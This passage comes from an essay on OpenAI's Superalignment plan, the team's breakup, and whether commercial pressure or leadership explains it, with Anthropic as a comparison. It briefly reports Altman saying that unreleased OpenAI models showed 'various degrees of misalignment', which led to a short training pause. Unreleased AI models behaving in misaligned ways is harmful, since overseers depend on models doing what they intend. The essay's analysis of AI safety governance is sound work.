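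Later evidence is more favorable to OpenAI. In August 2026 the company paused training of its upcoming model, Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards. In an interview that Mowshowitz quoted, Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was "a good time to slow down". OpenAI had noticed a reason to pause and acted on it, which the forecast's author had expected to be hard. But two weeks is much shorter than an indefinite pause, and most staff can wait that long without looking for other jobs.

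The forecaster assumed that the method would work, so the forecast's matches with later events can't show that the method doesn't. They support the claim that a company may fail to carry out a sound method.

### Was the company part of the plan?

A critic can object that it makes no sense to judge the plan apart from the company. OpenAI announced the method together with a team, a deadline and a promise of compute. Even the 2022 version needs someone to decide that a model isn't aligned well enough, hold back its successor, and give chips to research that earns nothing. If no available company will do this, the plan fails even if the method is sound.

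Leike's defense of the plan depended on the company's support. In December 2022 he thought it would be much easier to request extra resources than to get colleagues to stop their work. He may have been right, but according to Fortune's sources, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused requests for extra resources.

That same month, in the discussion of *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, a reader had asked Leike how well he thought OpenAI's leaders understood the risks of the approach. Leike replied at some length to the reader's other question, about philosophy, but not to this one. He was still working for those leaders, so a frank answer might have been difficult. The question was still a good one, because his argument depended on what they would do.

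This objection holds against the plan OpenAI announced in July 2023, since the company broke up the team more than three years before its deadline. People who worried less about AI because of the announcement had good reason to reconsider.

The objection is weaker against the method itself, because other people continued to use it. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* describes alignment bootstrapping as central to both DeepMind's and Anthropic's plans. The method also appears in plans that Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote independently.

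But a company can publish a plan and never carry it out, as OpenAI did. The same essay's author worried that AI companies might not use the method when the time came, whether or not it would work if used well.

### Would another company have done better?

Connor Leahy drew the broadest conclusion from Leike's resignation, writing that profit-maximizing companies will of course maximize profit and that it was never imaginable that they could bear such a huge risk responsibly. Salib (2024) wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that OpenAI and its competitors were all racing to build the most capable and autonomous systems they could. If competition caused the team's end, better leaders at OpenAI would not have been enough to save it.

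A LessWrong commenter found Leahy's remark funny because his own company, Conjecture, was legally for-profit and OpenAI was not. The commenter's point was that legal status is a poor guide to the pressures on an organization. This doesn't much weaken Leahy's argument, because if even a company controlled by a nonprofit put products first, commercial pressure may be stronger than the company's legal form suggests.

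Colin Fraser, who considered superalignment science fiction, suggested that OpenAI couldn't afford basic research. Mowshowitz found this implausible because OpenAI could raise money so easily, and thought a clash of cultures or a political fight was a more likely explanation. He also argued that cutting the team was bad business. Leike had warned that OpenAI wasn't ready for its next generation of models, and a company needs its products to do what it wants. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI acted against its commercial interest, and competition can't fully explain why it cut the team.

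Participants in the LessWrong discussion of the resignations disagreed about whether the outcome was inevitable. One thought OpenAI had competing factions, with Sutskever and Leike's side wanting the Superalignment team and Altman's side supporting it, tolerating it or agreeing to it for the publicity. This commenter argued that if OpenAI had wanted only publicity, it would have spent the money on advertising and lobbying, since the typical policymaker had probably never heard of Superalignment. The commenter thought things "could have gone quite differently", especially if the fight over Altman's job had ended another way.

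Ruthenis accepted most of this but thought it made little difference. He considered it fair to call the whole company's effort safety-washing if the faction that cared about appearances could drive out the other faction and cut its work. He also thought good publicity could have a longer-term purpose, because a record of taking the danger seriously would help OpenAI keep control of its work if the government later tried to nationalize or ban AGI research.

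If the team's fate depended on one boardroom fight, a company with different leaders might well have kept its promise, but if commercial pressure determines which faction wins, other companies will tend to break similar promises. Fortune's sources described trouble both before and after the boardroom fight, so their reports don't settle which explanation is right.

Some people had expected AI companies to behave more reasonably as AGI approached. A commenter on *OpenAI: Exodus* asked them whether they could still defend that view, perhaps by arguing that having Altman in charge was "uniquely bad luck". The commenter had also asked on Twitter about the safety culture at other AI companies and received no relevant answers. Mowshowitz's later criticism still focused on Altman. In *OpenAI #16*, he responded "No trust" to the New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman's trustworthiness.

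Anthropic is the most useful comparison. It competes with OpenAI and has continued to fund Leike's research, which shows that a company facing competition can support the method. But nobody has seen whether Anthropic would keep funding it if that meant falling behind. The March 2023 forecast also predicted that Anthropic's plan would run into similar difficulties, though it started from rather different ideas.
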